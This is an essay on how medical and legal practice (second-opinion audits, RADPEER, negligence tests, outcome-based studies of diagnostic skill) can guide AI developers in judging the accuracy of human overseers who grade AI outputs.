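Some pathologists objected to the American study of breast biopsies, saying that they ordinarily show difficult cases to colleagues. Hospitals keep records of these second opinions, and several have counted how often the second diagnosis differed from the first.

In 2012, two specialists at the Royal Marsden Hospital in London gave second opinions on 581 soft tissue cases. Rupani, Hallin and colleagues (2020) report in *Diagnostic Differences in Expert Second-Opinion Consultation Cases at a Tertiary Sarcoma Center* that the specialists changed the diagnosis in 38 percent of them. In 25 percent, the change was large enough to affect treatment.

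A cancer hospital in Kolkata reviews outside biopsies before treating patients. Dey, Lali and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of review of histopathology specimens at a tertiary oncology hospital*, examined 700 of these reviews and found major discordance in 17 percent, meaning the first diagnosis could have led to serious treatment errors. Another 5 percent had minor differences, and in 14 percent the hospital only made the diagnosis more precise.

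*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) covers 286 general medicine patients whom primary care practices had referred to the Mayo Clinic. The final diagnosis matched the referring one for 12 percent of patients, refined it for 66 percent and was distinctly different for 21 percent. A family doctor who writes "anemia" and a specialist who writes "iron deficiency anemia" do not disagree, so it would be misleading to add the last two figures and conclude that the first diagnosis was deficient for seven patients in eight.

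Vague first diagnoses also inflate the discordance figures for lymphoma. *Discrepancies in Lymphoma Diagnosis Over the Years* (Özkaya, Başsüllü and colleagues, 2017) found discordance in 46 percent of cases at an Istanbul hospital (774 of 1,698). In 316 of the 774, the first diagnosis was insufficient rather than contrary, and most of those were ambiguous, such as "lymphoma" with no type. At the Royal Marsden, where some referring pathologists had listed several possibilities, Rupani and colleagues compared only the favored one with the specialists' answer, so a pathologist who had put the right diagnosis second counted as discordant.

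### Why these are not error rates

Doctors tend to choose hard cases to send for a second opinion. The Royal Marsden also reviews the original diagnosis whenever another hospital transfers a patient for treatment, whether or not anyone doubts it. Two audits of these routine reviews found differences in 27 and 28 percent of cases, compared with 38 percent of cases sent for a second opinion. Binmadi, Alhindi and colleagues (2023), in *The value of a specialized second-opinion pathological diagnosis*, found major disagreement in 43 percent of 138 mouth and jaw cases in Saudi Arabia. They warn that this figure may be too high, because most of the cases came from surgeons or other clinicians who wanted the first diagnosis confirmed or refuted before they treated the patient.

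Suppose a laboratory reads 10,000 biopsies a year and sends the hardest 200 to a specialist, who changes the diagnosis in 76 of them, or 38 percent. If the specialist would also have changed 2 percent of the other 9,800, or 196, the laboratory's overall rate is 2.7 percent, not 38 percent, and most of the diagnoses the specialist would change are among the biopsies nobody sent. Similarly, an AI developer who reviews only the grades that overseers mark as doubtful will see a high rate of changes and may still miss most of the mistakes. Reviewing a random sample as well would fix both problems.

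The second reader also often has more information. Many of the laboratories that send biopsies to Kolkata cannot run the antibody stains and genetic tests that a lymphoma diagnosis requires. Dey and colleagues cite major discordance rates of only 6.3 and 2.2 percent at two American cancer centers, and attribute their own higher figure to the uneven quality of diagnostic services in the region. Where a missing test explains the difference, the first pathologist has not made an overseer error. But missing tests do not explain every difference. The Royal Marsden ran genetic tests in 32 percent of its cases, but its specialists made most of their changes to diagnoses just by looking at the tissue.

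Most audits assume that the second reader is right. In Istanbul, one expert reviewed every case, already knowing the first diagnosis. Two audits of scans tested the assumption. *Second-Opinion Subspecialty Consultations in Musculoskeletal Radiology* (2016) found clinically important differences in 610 of 2,326 examinations (26 percent). Pathology later provided an answer for 407 of these, and the second opinion was correct in 334 (82 percent). In *Second opinion interpretations by specialty radiologists at a pediatric hospital* (2012), the second reading was more accurate in 90 percent of the cases with a confirmed diagnosis.

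If the 82 percent rate held for all 610 differences, about 500 of the second opinions would be right and 110 wrong. That is good evidence for sending difficult scans to specialists, but a developer who automatically replaced the first reader's label with the second's would sometimes replace a correct label with a wrong one. The confirmed cases may also be atypical, since doctors seldom biopsy something nobody suspects.

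In another program, Health Imaging reports, radiologists reread more than 9,000 outside scans and found significant discrepancies in 176 of the original readings. They mailed their findings to the 139 radiologists responsible, and 85 percent of those who answered a survey agreed with the second reading. Their agreement comes close to meeting the definition of overseer error as a judgment that its author would withdraw. However, radiologists who disagreed may have been less likely to reply, and some who agreed may have been deferring to a larger hospital.

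### Grading how excusable a miss was

Radiologists have tried to build the distinction between a mistake and a reasonable difference into their everyday work. The American College of Radiology runs a peer review program called RADPEER. When a radiologist reads a new scan and the patient has an older one of the same area, the radiologist also scores the older report. ACR's *RADPEER Instructions and FAQ* gives three scores:

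- 1: the reviewer agrees with the report.
- 2: there is a discrepancy, but radiologists would not ordinarily be expected to make the finding. The instructions call this an "understandable miss".
- 3: there is a discrepancy, and radiologists should make the finding most of the time.

The reviewer can add a letter to a score of 2 or 3 to show whether the discrepancy is likely to matter clinically. A department chair or committee then reviews every 3 and every 2 marked as likely to matter.

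A score of 2 means the radiologist's miss was understandable, but the report can still be wrong. If the older scan shows a faint tumor and the radiologist reported none, the report is wrong even if many colleagues would also have missed the tumor. A model trained on that report learns the same error whether the miss was understandable or careless. The score is therefore more useful for deciding whether an overseer needs retraining than whether to correct a label.

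Reviewers also struggle to agree on the scores. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), 21 specialist radiologists used an older, four-point version of the scale to score 25 cases from one department's discrepancy records. Their kappa was 0.11, and it rose to only 0.20 when the researchers reduced the scale to whether a case needed further review. In 20 of the 25 cases, the radiologists disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy.

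The last figure sounds worse than it is, because large groups are rarely unanimous. If each radiologist independently had a 93 percent chance of seeing a discrepancy, at least one of the 21 would still disagree with the rest in nearly 80 percent of cases. Drawing every case from a file of discrepancies would also have lowered kappa. Even so, a kappa of 0.11 gives little reason to trust any one reviewer's score.

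In the musculoskeletal audit, by contrast, reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.93 when they graded how much two reports differed and whether the difference would change treatment. Their cases were more varied, which would have raised the kappa. But their task was also easier, because they could compare two written reports, while a RADPEER reviewer has to imagine what other competent radiologists would have seen. AI developers will probably get more reliable answers by asking reviewers what an overseer missed, and how much it matters, than by asking whether the miss was excusable.

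Some reviewers may be more forgiving than others. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* cites earlier work in which individual radiologists' rates of score 2 ranged from 0 to 7.3 percent within one institution, and suggests that scoring habits may be one reason for such differences. Published studies of RADPEER usually report discrepancies in 2.9 to 4.4 percent of reviews, far below the rates in second-opinion audits. Routine scans are easier than referred ones, but colleagues may also be reluctant to mark one another down. ACR's *RADPEER* page says the college has announced a replacement that will combine scoring with meetings where radiologists learn from one another's cases.

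### Reviewers who know how the case ended

A RADPEER reviewer judges the old report with the new scan on the screen. If a tumor has grown in the meantime, its trace on the earlier scan may look obvious, which psychologists call hindsight bias. A related problem, outcome bias, is judging a decision more harshly because it turned out badly.

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney measured outcome bias among doctors. They took 21 cases of temporary or permanent harm connected with anesthesia and wrote a twin of each, changing only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. They randomly divided the cases and their twins into two sets and gave them to 112 anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study. The anesthesiologists rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

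Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. Ratings were significantly harsher when the harm was more severe in 15 of the 21 pairs.

In experiments on medical decisions and gambles, Baron and Hershey (1988) found that participants rated a decision-maker's thinking as better when the result was good, even though they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. Those who were asked felt that they should ignore the result. These experiments had already ruled out one possible defense of the anesthesiologists, that a bad outcome is evidence of bad care because case notes leave things out.

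PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, advises hospitals not to tell reviewers the outcome when they classify diagnostic mistakes. AI developers should do the same when they investigate an overseer who approved a harmful reply. A reviewer who knows a patient died will probably see the danger in the reply more easily than the overseer did. Developers can check for this effect by copying Caplan and colleagues' design, giving the same reply and grade to two groups of reviewers and telling only one group about the harm.

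### What the courts protect

Judges in medical negligence cases usually know that the patient came to harm, and they often hear eminent experts on both sides. In England they start with the Bolam test, from a 1957 case. A doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors accepts what the doctor did, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The Court of Appeal's *EXP v Barker* (2017) recounts how later cases developed the test.

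In *Maynard* (1984), two doctors thought a patient probably had tuberculosis. They operated before her test results arrived because the less likely possibility, Hodgkin's disease, was fatal unless treated early. She had tuberculosis, and the surgery harmed her. The trial judge preferred the experts who considered the operation unreasonable. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that a judge's preference is not enough to establish negligence when both views are within the range of reasonable professional opinion. The experts had different thresholds for how likely a fatal disease must be before it justifies risky surgery, and the ruling allowed for both.

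*Bolitho* (1997) added the condition that the experts' opinion must have a logical basis. If the opinion depends on weighing risks against benefits, the experts must have weighed them and reached a defensible conclusion. A judge can reject a professional opinion that does not withstand logical analysis, but Lord Browne-Wilkinson expected this to happen rarely.

Some American states have a similar rule, the "two schools of thought" doctrine. Pennsylvania's version, set out by the state's Supreme Court in *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), protects a doctor if a considerable number of recognized and respected specialists advocate the same treatment. Bolam requires no particular number of supporters, so the Pennsylvania rule is harder for a small minority to satisfy.

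All three rules are better suited to choosing between treatments than to reading a slide. In *Muller* (2017), a pathologist diagnosed a harmless ulcer from a biopsy of a man's foot, but the man had melanoma. 12KBW's *Bolam attack* (2017), a commentary by barristers, explains that Mr Justice Kerr doubted whether Bolam was appropriate for a missed diagnosis. Kerr objected that experts with opposing views of a slide "cannot both be right", as quoted in the Quarterly Medical Law Review's *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2020). He applied Bolam and Bolitho "with regret" because an earlier decision, *Penney*, obliged him to.

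The Southend case concerned a missed infection. According to the Clinical Negligence Blog's *Falling outside the principles of pure diagnosis cases* (2020), the judge first had to find, as a fact, what the correct diagnosis was likely to have been, and only then asked whether the doctors' assessment was negligent.

The same two questions arose in *EXP v Barker*. In 1999 a neuroradiologist, Simon Barker, reviewed a woman's brain scan and did not report an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Twelve years later an aneurysm burst and left her severely disabled. Two leading neuroradiologists examined the old scan for the trial, and one saw an aneurysm where the other saw normal anatomy. The later aneurysm was in the same place as the feature they disagreed about, which was strong evidence that it had already been there in 1999. But the trial judge had to decide without hindsight whether a competent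 radiologist would have reported an aneurysm, using only the old scan and the experts' opinions of it.

An AI developer can treat a disputed label in the same way. Reviewers can use anything learned later to help decide whether the label is right, but they should assess whether the overseer judged competently using only what the overseer had at the time. If the label is wrong but the judgment was competent, the developer should correct the label and leave the overseer's record alone.

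### The legal tests as rules for expert feedback

Suppose a developer kept every disputed grade that passed a legal test and replaced the rest. The table shows how each rule would apply to some invented disputes about a chatbot's replies.

| Disputed grade | Bolam | Bolam with Bolitho | Two schools of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician fails a reply for leaving out an ambulance instruction that it contains | Replace | Replace | Replace |
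| A third of physicians fail a reply because they want anyone with recurrent chest tightness seen the same day | Keep | Keep, if they have considered the cost of needless visits | Keep |
| Six specialists with good reasons fail a reply that nearly everyone else passes | Keep | Keep | Probably replace |
| Most physicians pass a reply with a dose that recent trials found dangerous | Keep | Replace, if someone produces the trials | Keep |
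| One physician fails a reply because of a drug interaction that her colleagues have never heard of | Replace | Replace | Replace |

The rules work well for the first two disputes, because they reject an obvious slip and protect a difference in threshold that careful physicians can defend. For the six specialists, Bolam is the better rule, since a developer who required a considerable number of supporters would discard expertise that few people have.

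The last two disputes are about facts, and the number of supporters is a poor guide to who is right. The physician who knows about the drug interaction is right, but she fails every test because no body of opinion supports her. Bolitho does not help her, because it only allows a court to remove protection from a view that already has supporters.

A finding of negligence can damage a doctor's finances and reputation, so it makes sense for courts to spare a doctor who did what respected colleagues would have done. Developers have no similar reason to protect a wrong label. If a chatbot learns a dangerous dose from the label, the dose is equally harmful to patients however many physicians approved it.

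A whole profession can also be wrong, and Bolam would then protect everyone in it. An expert report in the Barker litigation relied on a 1998 study suggesting that surgery was unlikely to help patients with small, unruptured aneurysms, and said that doctors widely regarded the study as definitive. Critics attacked the study's methods and patient selection, and in 2002 a neurosurgery journal published articles contradicting its conclusions. If the report was right about how doctors regarded the study, a surgeon who followed the study in 1999 would have had the support of a responsible body of opinion, regardless of the quality of the evidence.

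RADPEER has the same weakness. If radiologists are generally taught to overlook a certain sign, missing it is an "understandable miss" by definition.

The Bolitho test is meant to deal with this problem, but logical analysis cannot detect a false premise, such as a wrong maximum dose. Someone has to bring the contrary evidence, because judges seldom know enough medicine to find it themselves. A developer can strengthen the test by having someone outside the group of graders check the factual claims behind a disputed grade, including claims that all the graders accept.

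Experts who support a judgment also have to be independent. In the Barker case, the expert who considered the scan normal had trained Barker, written a paper with him and helped his career, and had not disclosed this. The trial judge saw force in the expert's opinion but gave it much less weight for that reason. The Court of Appeal agreed, and added that the judge could properly have excluded the evidence. Physicians whom a developer recruits from one hospital, or trains with one set of examples, may support one another's grades for similar reasons. The developer may also prefer whichever standard makes its system look safer, so someone without a stake in the score should decide which disputed grades to keep.

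## Using outcomes to find out who was right

In the Barker case, an aneurysm that burst twelve years after a brain scan helped to show what the scan had contained. Hospitals hold millions of similar records, which include a doctor's judgment and later evidence of whether it was right. Chan and colleagues used such records to estimate how much radiologists differ in skill and how much in their thresholds. They chose pneumonia because a missed case eventually produces clear symptoms, according to *Missed diagnoses*, a summary from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where two of them work.

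### Pneumonia in veterans' emergency rooms

The study began with about 5.5 million chest X-rays taken between 1999 and 2015 in emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. It excluded some of them, such as X-rays of patients who had had another chest X-ray in the previous month, which left 4.66 million X-rays and 3,199 radiologists.

The analysis used only one radiologist's judgment of each X-ray, so the researchers could not compare two readings of the same image. Instead, they relied on the fact that an X-ray usually goes to whoever is on call, so radiologists working at the same place and time should receive similar patients. They tested this with 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. These strongly predicted who would be diagnosed with pneumonia, but barely predicted whether the patient's radiologist diagnosed it often. Because patients were not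 perfectly matched across radiologists, the researchers repeated the main analysis in 44 of the 104 local hospital systems, where they found no significant sorting of patients by age.

A case counted as a miss if the patient went home without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one between 12 hours and 10 days after the X-ray. A radiologist's miss rate is the number of misses divided by all her patients, including those she diagnosed. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9 to 12.3 percent. Moving a patient from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a miss from 0.2 to 1.8 percent.

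### More diagnoses and more misses

Suppose two radiologists rank X-rays identically by how likely they are to show pneumonia, but she has a lower threshold for diagnosing it than he does. Given the same patients, she diagnoses everyone he does and 20 more. She misses 5 fewer cases than he does if 5 of those 20 have pneumonia, and the same number if none do, but she can't miss more. Among equally skilled radiologists with similar patients, each extra diagnosis must therefore change the number of misses by between −1 and 0.

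Chan and colleagues found a slope of +0.29, meaning that radiologists who made 100 more diagnoses also missed about 29 more cases. In the 44 better-matched hospital systems, the slope was 0.34. Differences in patients' recorded characteristics would have produced a slope of only 0.10 in the full data and 0.02 in the 44 systems. The researchers also tried 1,024 combinations of statistical controls, and none brought the slope close to zero. The radiologists who diagnose most must therefore be less skilled on average, and their lower skill must cause more misses than their lower thresholds prevent.

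Patients whose radiologists diagnose pneumonia more often receive more antibiotics and return with pneumonia more often. An analyst who assumed that the radiologists differed only in their thresholds would reach the absurd conclusion that antibiotics cause pneumonia.

To estimate the size of each difference, the researchers fitted a model in which each radiologist receives a signal of the patient's true condition. A radiologist's skill is the correlation between her signal and that condition. This correlation averaged 0.85, and ranged from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The average radiologist treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm, with a range from 5.60 to 7.91. In simulations, giving everyone average skill reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 39 percent and in miss rates by 78 percent. Giving everyone the same preferences instead reduced variation in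 diagnosis rates by 29 percent and had no significant effect on miss rates.

These percentages rest on more assumptions than the positive slope does, including that the signals follow a bell-shaped distribution. They also describe differences between radiologists' overall diagnosis rates. Two radiologists can each diagnose 10 percent of patients and still disagree about many individual patients, so the 39 percent is not the share of disagreements that are errors.

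The part due to preferences is not all legitimate disagreement either. In the model, "preferences" covers anything that moves a radiologist away from the best threshold for her skill, including financial incentives and mistaken beliefs about her own accuracy. An overconfident radiologist will set her threshold too high, and the data will make her look like someone who cares less about misses.

### When a less skilled reader should diagnose more

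Like a less skilled overseer, a less skilled radiologist has reason to say yes more often when misses are much worse than false alarms. Chan and colleagues' formula for the best threshold is

τ* = [ν − √(1 − α²) × Φ⁻¹(β / (1 + β))] / α

where α is the radiologist's skill, β is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, and ν is higher when pneumonia is rarer. The table applies the formula to 10,000 patients, using the study's estimate that 5.1 percent of patients at risk have pneumonia. Both radiologists consider a miss 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. The last column adds up the harm, counting each miss as 6.71 false alarms.

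| | Diagnoses | Misses | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill 0.93, best threshold | 947 | 53 | 490 | 846 |
| Skill 0.76, best threshold | 1,177 | 154 | 821 | 1,854 |
| Skill 0.76, limited to 947 diagnoses | 947 | 187 | 624 | 1,879 |

The less skilled radiologist diagnoses more patients than her colleague and also misses more cases, although they have the same values. Limiting her to her colleague's rate of diagnosis would prevent 197 false alarms but add 33 misses, which are as bad as 221 false alarms, so the limit would do slightly more harm than good. Raising her skill to her colleague's level would cut the harm from her errors by more than half.

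The researchers' simulations support the same conclusion. A single threshold for all radiologists left patients worse off than under current practice, and thresholds tailored to each radiologist's skill helped only a little. Pairing radiologists at random and combining their impressions closed 35 percent of the gap between current practice and perfect diagnosis. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that the two radiologists' mistakes are unrelated. These results suggest that AI oversight would improve more from training overseers or combining their independent judgments than from giving them all the same quota of flags.

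### Studies that start from other assumptions

In *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2016) examined 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients and asked which doctors ordered CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung. Doctors ordered scans for 3.8 percent of patients, and 6.9 percent of the scans found an embolism. Doctors who ordered the most scans found the fewest embolisms per scan.

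Abaluck and colleagues' model explains this by differences in doctors' thresholds for testing and assumes that doctors all rank patients in the same way. The pattern fits that explanation, because a doctor who tests more will reach patients at lower risk. But less skilled doctors who tested more would also find fewer embolisms per scan, so the pattern alone cannot show which explanation is right. Missed embolisms can distinguish the two, but these data do not include embolisms in patients who were never scanned.

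Even with a shared ranking, the study found that error played a large role. Doctors gave too little weight to recognized risk factors in patients' medical histories, and sometimes too much to symptoms. Under the study's assumptions about costs and benefits, 84 percent of doctors tested too much. Ending the excess testing would raise the net benefit of testing by 60 percent, while weighing the risk factors correctly would raise it by more than 300 percent.

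*Diagnosing Expertise* (Currie and MacLeod, 2014) focuses on doctors' skill. Chan and colleagues describe the later published version as assuming that doctors share preferences but differ in skill. Currie and MacLeod used births in New Jersey from 1997 to 2006 to score how suitable each woman was for a cesarean section, then measured how sharply each doctor's use of the operation rose with that score. A doctor with a steep slope operates mainly on women who need it, while one with a flat slope operates on too many low-risk women and too few high-risk women.

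An increase of one standard deviation in this kind of diagnostic skill was associated with 15.5 percent fewer cesareans and 15.3 percent fewer bad outcomes among women in the lower-risk half. Among women in the higher-risk half, it was associated with 5.5 percent more cesareans and 9.1 percent fewer bad outcomes. The suitability score came from ordinary practice in New Jersey, so without data on outcomes, a doctor who departed from local custom because she knew better would have looked unskilled.

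Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, avoid choosing between the two assumptions. They trained a model to predict which emergency patients would test positive for a heart attack, using part of the data from 246,265 visits to one hospital. They then looked in the remaining data for groups of patients whom doctors seemed to test too much or too little.

The researchers did not assume that the model was right, since doctors can see things that it cannot, such as how ill a patient looks. When they added electrocardiograms, which the main model lacked, the predicted risk fell for all the highest-risk patients whom doctors had left untested, so the doctors evidently had information the model lacked. Yet in the month after their visits, the untested patients whom the main model rated high-risk had serious heart problems at rates above the threshold at which clinical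 guidelines recommend testing. Many of them had not even received an electrocardiogram, so it is unlikely that their doctors had recognized the danger and judged them too frail for treatment.

Differences in testing rates between shifts provided another check. High-risk patients who happened to arrive when staff were testing the most were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die over the next year, a reduction of about a third. Yet 62 percent of the tests doctors ordered cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved. A doctor who merely feared missing heart attacks would test too many low-risk patients but would not also fail to test high-risk ones. Doing both is therefore evidence of error, because no choice of testing threshold would justify it.

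### Outcomes that nobody sees

A doctor's decision often determines whether anyone learns the true diagnosis. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether she had pneumonia, so Chan and colleagues could observe misses but not false alarms. With CT scans, false alarms can be observed but misses cannot, because only tested patients have a result. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of lenders, who see whether people repay only if they grant the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

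Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, show how badly missing outcomes can limit what we learn from the data. They studied bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's recommendation. The law allowed the judges to consider only whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. Jailed defendants could do neither, so the data don't show how they would have behaved if released. The share of judges who were less accurate than the algorithm is 98 percent if all the jailed defendants would have behaved well, and zero if all of them would have misbehaved.

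Because cases were assigned to judges nearly at random, the researchers could narrow that range. Judges saw similar defendants but released different shares of those within a given band of risk scores. The researchers plotted misconduct against the share released and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone, to estimate how the algorithm's choices would have turned out. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that a lenient judge would not look inaccurate merely for being lenient.

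When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of them did worse than it and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than chance. In a survey, the less accurate judges reported putting more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the more accurate ones reported putting more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money. These results rely on extrapolating beyond the observed data, which is always risky, but other methods of extrapolation gave similar results.

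Decisions can also change the outcome. If doctors expect a patient to remain unconscious after a cardiac arrest and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and the death seems to confirm their prediction. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) treats such patients as having no observed recovery outcome, and uses experts' judgments of what would have happened if life support had continued. But experts may disagree about that too, which is the problem that observed outcomes were supposed to solve.

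Some outcomes arrive too late to use. Pneumonia becomes apparent within days, but it may take years to learn the significance of atypia in a breast biopsy, and a developer may have replaced an AI system several times by then.

Even a prompt and accurate outcome is weak evidence of whether a single decision was right. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that the result of a choice usually depends on how some uncertainty resolves. A radiologist who considers a miss 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose pneumonia once its probability reaches 1/7.71, or 13 percent. Among patients exactly at that threshold, 87 percent of her pneumonia diagnoses will be false alarms, even though making them was not an error. Outcomes are informative about her judgment only over many cases, and looking at many cases also leaves less room for the outcome bias that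 affects people reviewing a single one.

### Assigning AI outputs at random

Angelova and colleagues have already applied a version of this design to automated recommendations, since the bail judges they studied were overseeing an algorithm. Nobody appears to have applied the full design to experts who grade a language model's answers or code, so the suggestion to use it there is an inference from the medical and legal studies. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which concerns college advisors who use an algorithm, recommends randomly assigning advisors to students to separate the effect of human discretion from that of the tool.

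A developer would have software assign outputs to overseers at random, within each subject and week, and prevent overseers from skipping or exchanging them. If difficult outputs went to the most experienced overseers, those overseers would seem to miss the most errors. The developer would also need a later check that does not depend on the overseer's grade, such as tests for a computer program, a measured result like a patient's recovery, or a record of incidents.

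When overseers review code, a developer can run hidden tests on every program in an isolated environment, including the programs that overseers rejected. The results reveal false alarms as well as misses, so the developer can calculate each overseer's skill and threshold directly. With medical replies, the developer would see outcomes only for those that overseers passed, because it would be unethical to send patients the replies flagged as dangerous.

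The test that Chan and colleagues used on radiologists still works in that case. Suppose two overseers each receive 10,000 randomly assigned medical replies. The first flags 1,200, and the replies she passes lead to 60 incidents. The second flags 900, and the replies he passes lead to 40. If they were equally skilled, the first should have no more incidents than the second, apart from chance, because she flags more replies. The standard error of the difference is about √(60 + 40), or 10, so a gap of 20 is only just large enough to suggest that she is less skilled. If incidents were a hundred times rarer, the comparison would be useless. Chan and colleagues had an average of about 1,460 X-rays per radiologist, and got a precise answer by pooling data from thousands of radiologists.

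Incident records are incomplete because many users never report harm. If users are equally likely to report harm whichever overseer graded the reply, the missing reports lower both overseers' incident counts without favoring either one. But an overseer who is especially good at catching a kind of harm that nobody reports will get no credit for it.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study of AI-written code, contains several of the necessary parts. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 patches by AI systems from 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. In the one project with two participating maintainers, METR divided the patches between them at random. After adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that about half of the patches that had passed the automated tests were not good enough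 to merge.

METR compared the tests with the maintainers and did not try to separate the maintainers' skill from their thresholds. Its data would have been poorly suited to that because 265 of the patches had already passed the tests, and reviewers who see almost no failing patches have little chance to show whether they can catch one. A study of overseers would have to include failing patches and hide the test results from the reviewers, whereas METR told its maintainers that the patches had passed.

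The maintainers also accepted only 68 percent of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged. Some of the rejections may reflect occasion noise or different standards, but the maintainers also lacked their usual testing tools and were reviewing old versions of the software. The repeated review alone is not enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

Tests are sometimes wrong too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests written for one change can be too strict and reject other valid solutions. In 1 of the 27 issues they checked, METR's maintainers found a valid solution that the tests had rejected. They also rejected some patches that passed every test but, in their view, did not fix the problem.

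Other patches worked but were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. If a developer treats the tests as the truth, a maintainer who rejects working but untidy code will seem to raise false alarms, even though she may be applying a defensible standard that the tests don't measure. The bail study avoided this problem because the law had set a single objective. An AI developer has to set a single objective in the rubric before using outcomes to decide who was right.

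Companies already collect outcomes for the code they accept. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 proposed code changes at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. The load on each reviewer doubled, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet engineers did not reverse or repair accepted changes any more often than before. Hurried review may have done little damage, automated reviewers may have caught the faults, or the faults may not have surfaced yet. The company did not randomly assign changes to careful and hurried reviewers, so its records cannot show which explanation is right.

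Developers also can't use later repairs to judge rejected code, because it never went into use. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), which tracks repairs to AI-written changes after projects accept them, cites a finding that only 35.7 percent of rejected changes reflected clear failures by the AI. A developer who counted every rejection as a fault in the code would often be wrong. Where mistakes do little harm, the developer can accept a small random share of the outputs that overseers rejected and see what happens. That would be irresponsible for a reply that might recommend an overdose, so the developer would have to ask more experts instead.

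## Adjudication panels and experts' stated reasons

When outcomes are missing, a developer can ask more experts to form an adjudication panel. The panel reviews cases, often those on which the first readers disagreed, and decides on a reference answer for each. Medical researchers use these panels to evaluate tests for conditions that no single measurement can confirm.

### How a panel works

In *Taking a closer look*, a German trial of an app that summarizes patients' medical histories in urgent care, the researchers recruited a panel of three general practitioners to determine how often the doctors on duty had made the right diagnosis. Each panelist had at least ten years' experience and had played no earlier part in the project. The panel received the cases in random order, without the original diagnoses, the treatments or the patients' trial groups. It also received any answers that patients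 had given to a survey two to three weeks after the visit, which the doctors on duty could not have had. Two of the three members first read each case independently and recorded a diagnosis.

Other panels reach their answers differently. *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 318 medical studies from 2012 to 2022 that used a panel as the reference standard. Nearly a third of them tested AI or other software.

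| Type of panel | First step | How it settles differences | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Experts judge alone | A rule such as majority vote, or the researchers drop the case | 33% |
| Consensus | Experts discuss every case | Discussion, then a vote or an extra expert if necessary | 27% |
| Staged | Experts judge alone | They discuss only the disputed cases | 11% |
| Tiebreaker | Experts judge alone | Another expert decides the disputed cases | 8% |
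| Unclear | – | – | 21% |

The most common panel size was three. Many independent panels had only two members, and the studies did not explain what happened when the two disagreed. Thirteen percent of the studies did not give the panel size. *The LEADING guideline*, a set of reporting standards for expert panels, was written because none of the established guidelines for medical studies covered panels fully.

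In 18 percent of the studies, the panel could see the result of the test under evaluation. This can cause incorporation bias, in which the panel leans towards the test's answer and so makes the test look more accurate than it is. The same would happen if physicians could see an AI judge's verdict while settling the reference grade for a chatbot's reply. But withholding the result can deprive the panel of useful evidence. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)*, the protocol for a study of bowel scans, describes a compromise in which the panel forms an opinion without the result, then sees it and makes a final decision. The METRIC researchers considered this too slow for a study of their size. It would be quicker with chatbot replies, because software can reveal the AI judge's verdict as soon as a physician submits a grade, and store the grades given before and after. If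 a developer can run only one round, Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend withholding the result from the panel.

Panels also differ in what they record. Only 5 percent of the studies asked the experts how certain they were about each patient. Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues (2018), in *Dichotomization of the reference standard*, used simulations to show that forcing a panel to answer yes or no can bias estimates of a test's accuracy. Suppose a panel reviews ten replies and thinks each is 70 percent likely to be unsafe. If it must answer yes or no, it will record all ten as unsafe, although about three are probably safe. An AI judge that correctly passes those three will be marked wrong on each of them. The panel could avoid this by recording "70 percent" for each reply.

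### Voting and discussion

The easiest way to settle a difference is to vote. In *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions*, Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) measured how much voting helps, using the 6,900 readings from the American study of breast biopsies. They combined the readings of every possible set of three pathologists who had read the same slide. If the first two agreed, their diagnosis stood. If not, the third reading decided, and if all three differed, the simulation used the middle diagnosis. The table gives results for some of the 12 rules about when to seek a second opinion.

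| Who gets a second opinion | Diagnoses that differ from the reference panel's |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 24.7% |
| Only slides first read as invasive cancer | 23.9% |
| Slides for which the pathologist wanted one or laboratory policy required one | 19.2% |
| Every slide | 18.1% |
| Every slide, with only high-volume pathologists | 14.3% |

Many American laboratories require a second opinion on new diagnoses of invasive cancer, but that rule hardly helped, because pathologists already agree about invasive cancer. Getting a second opinion only when the pathologist had doubts or laboratory policy required one achieved most of the improvement that a second opinion on every slide would bring. Second opinions also helped on slides that the pathologists had not found difficult, though by less. An AI developer with little money for review could therefore start with the grades that overseers themselves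 mark as doubtful.

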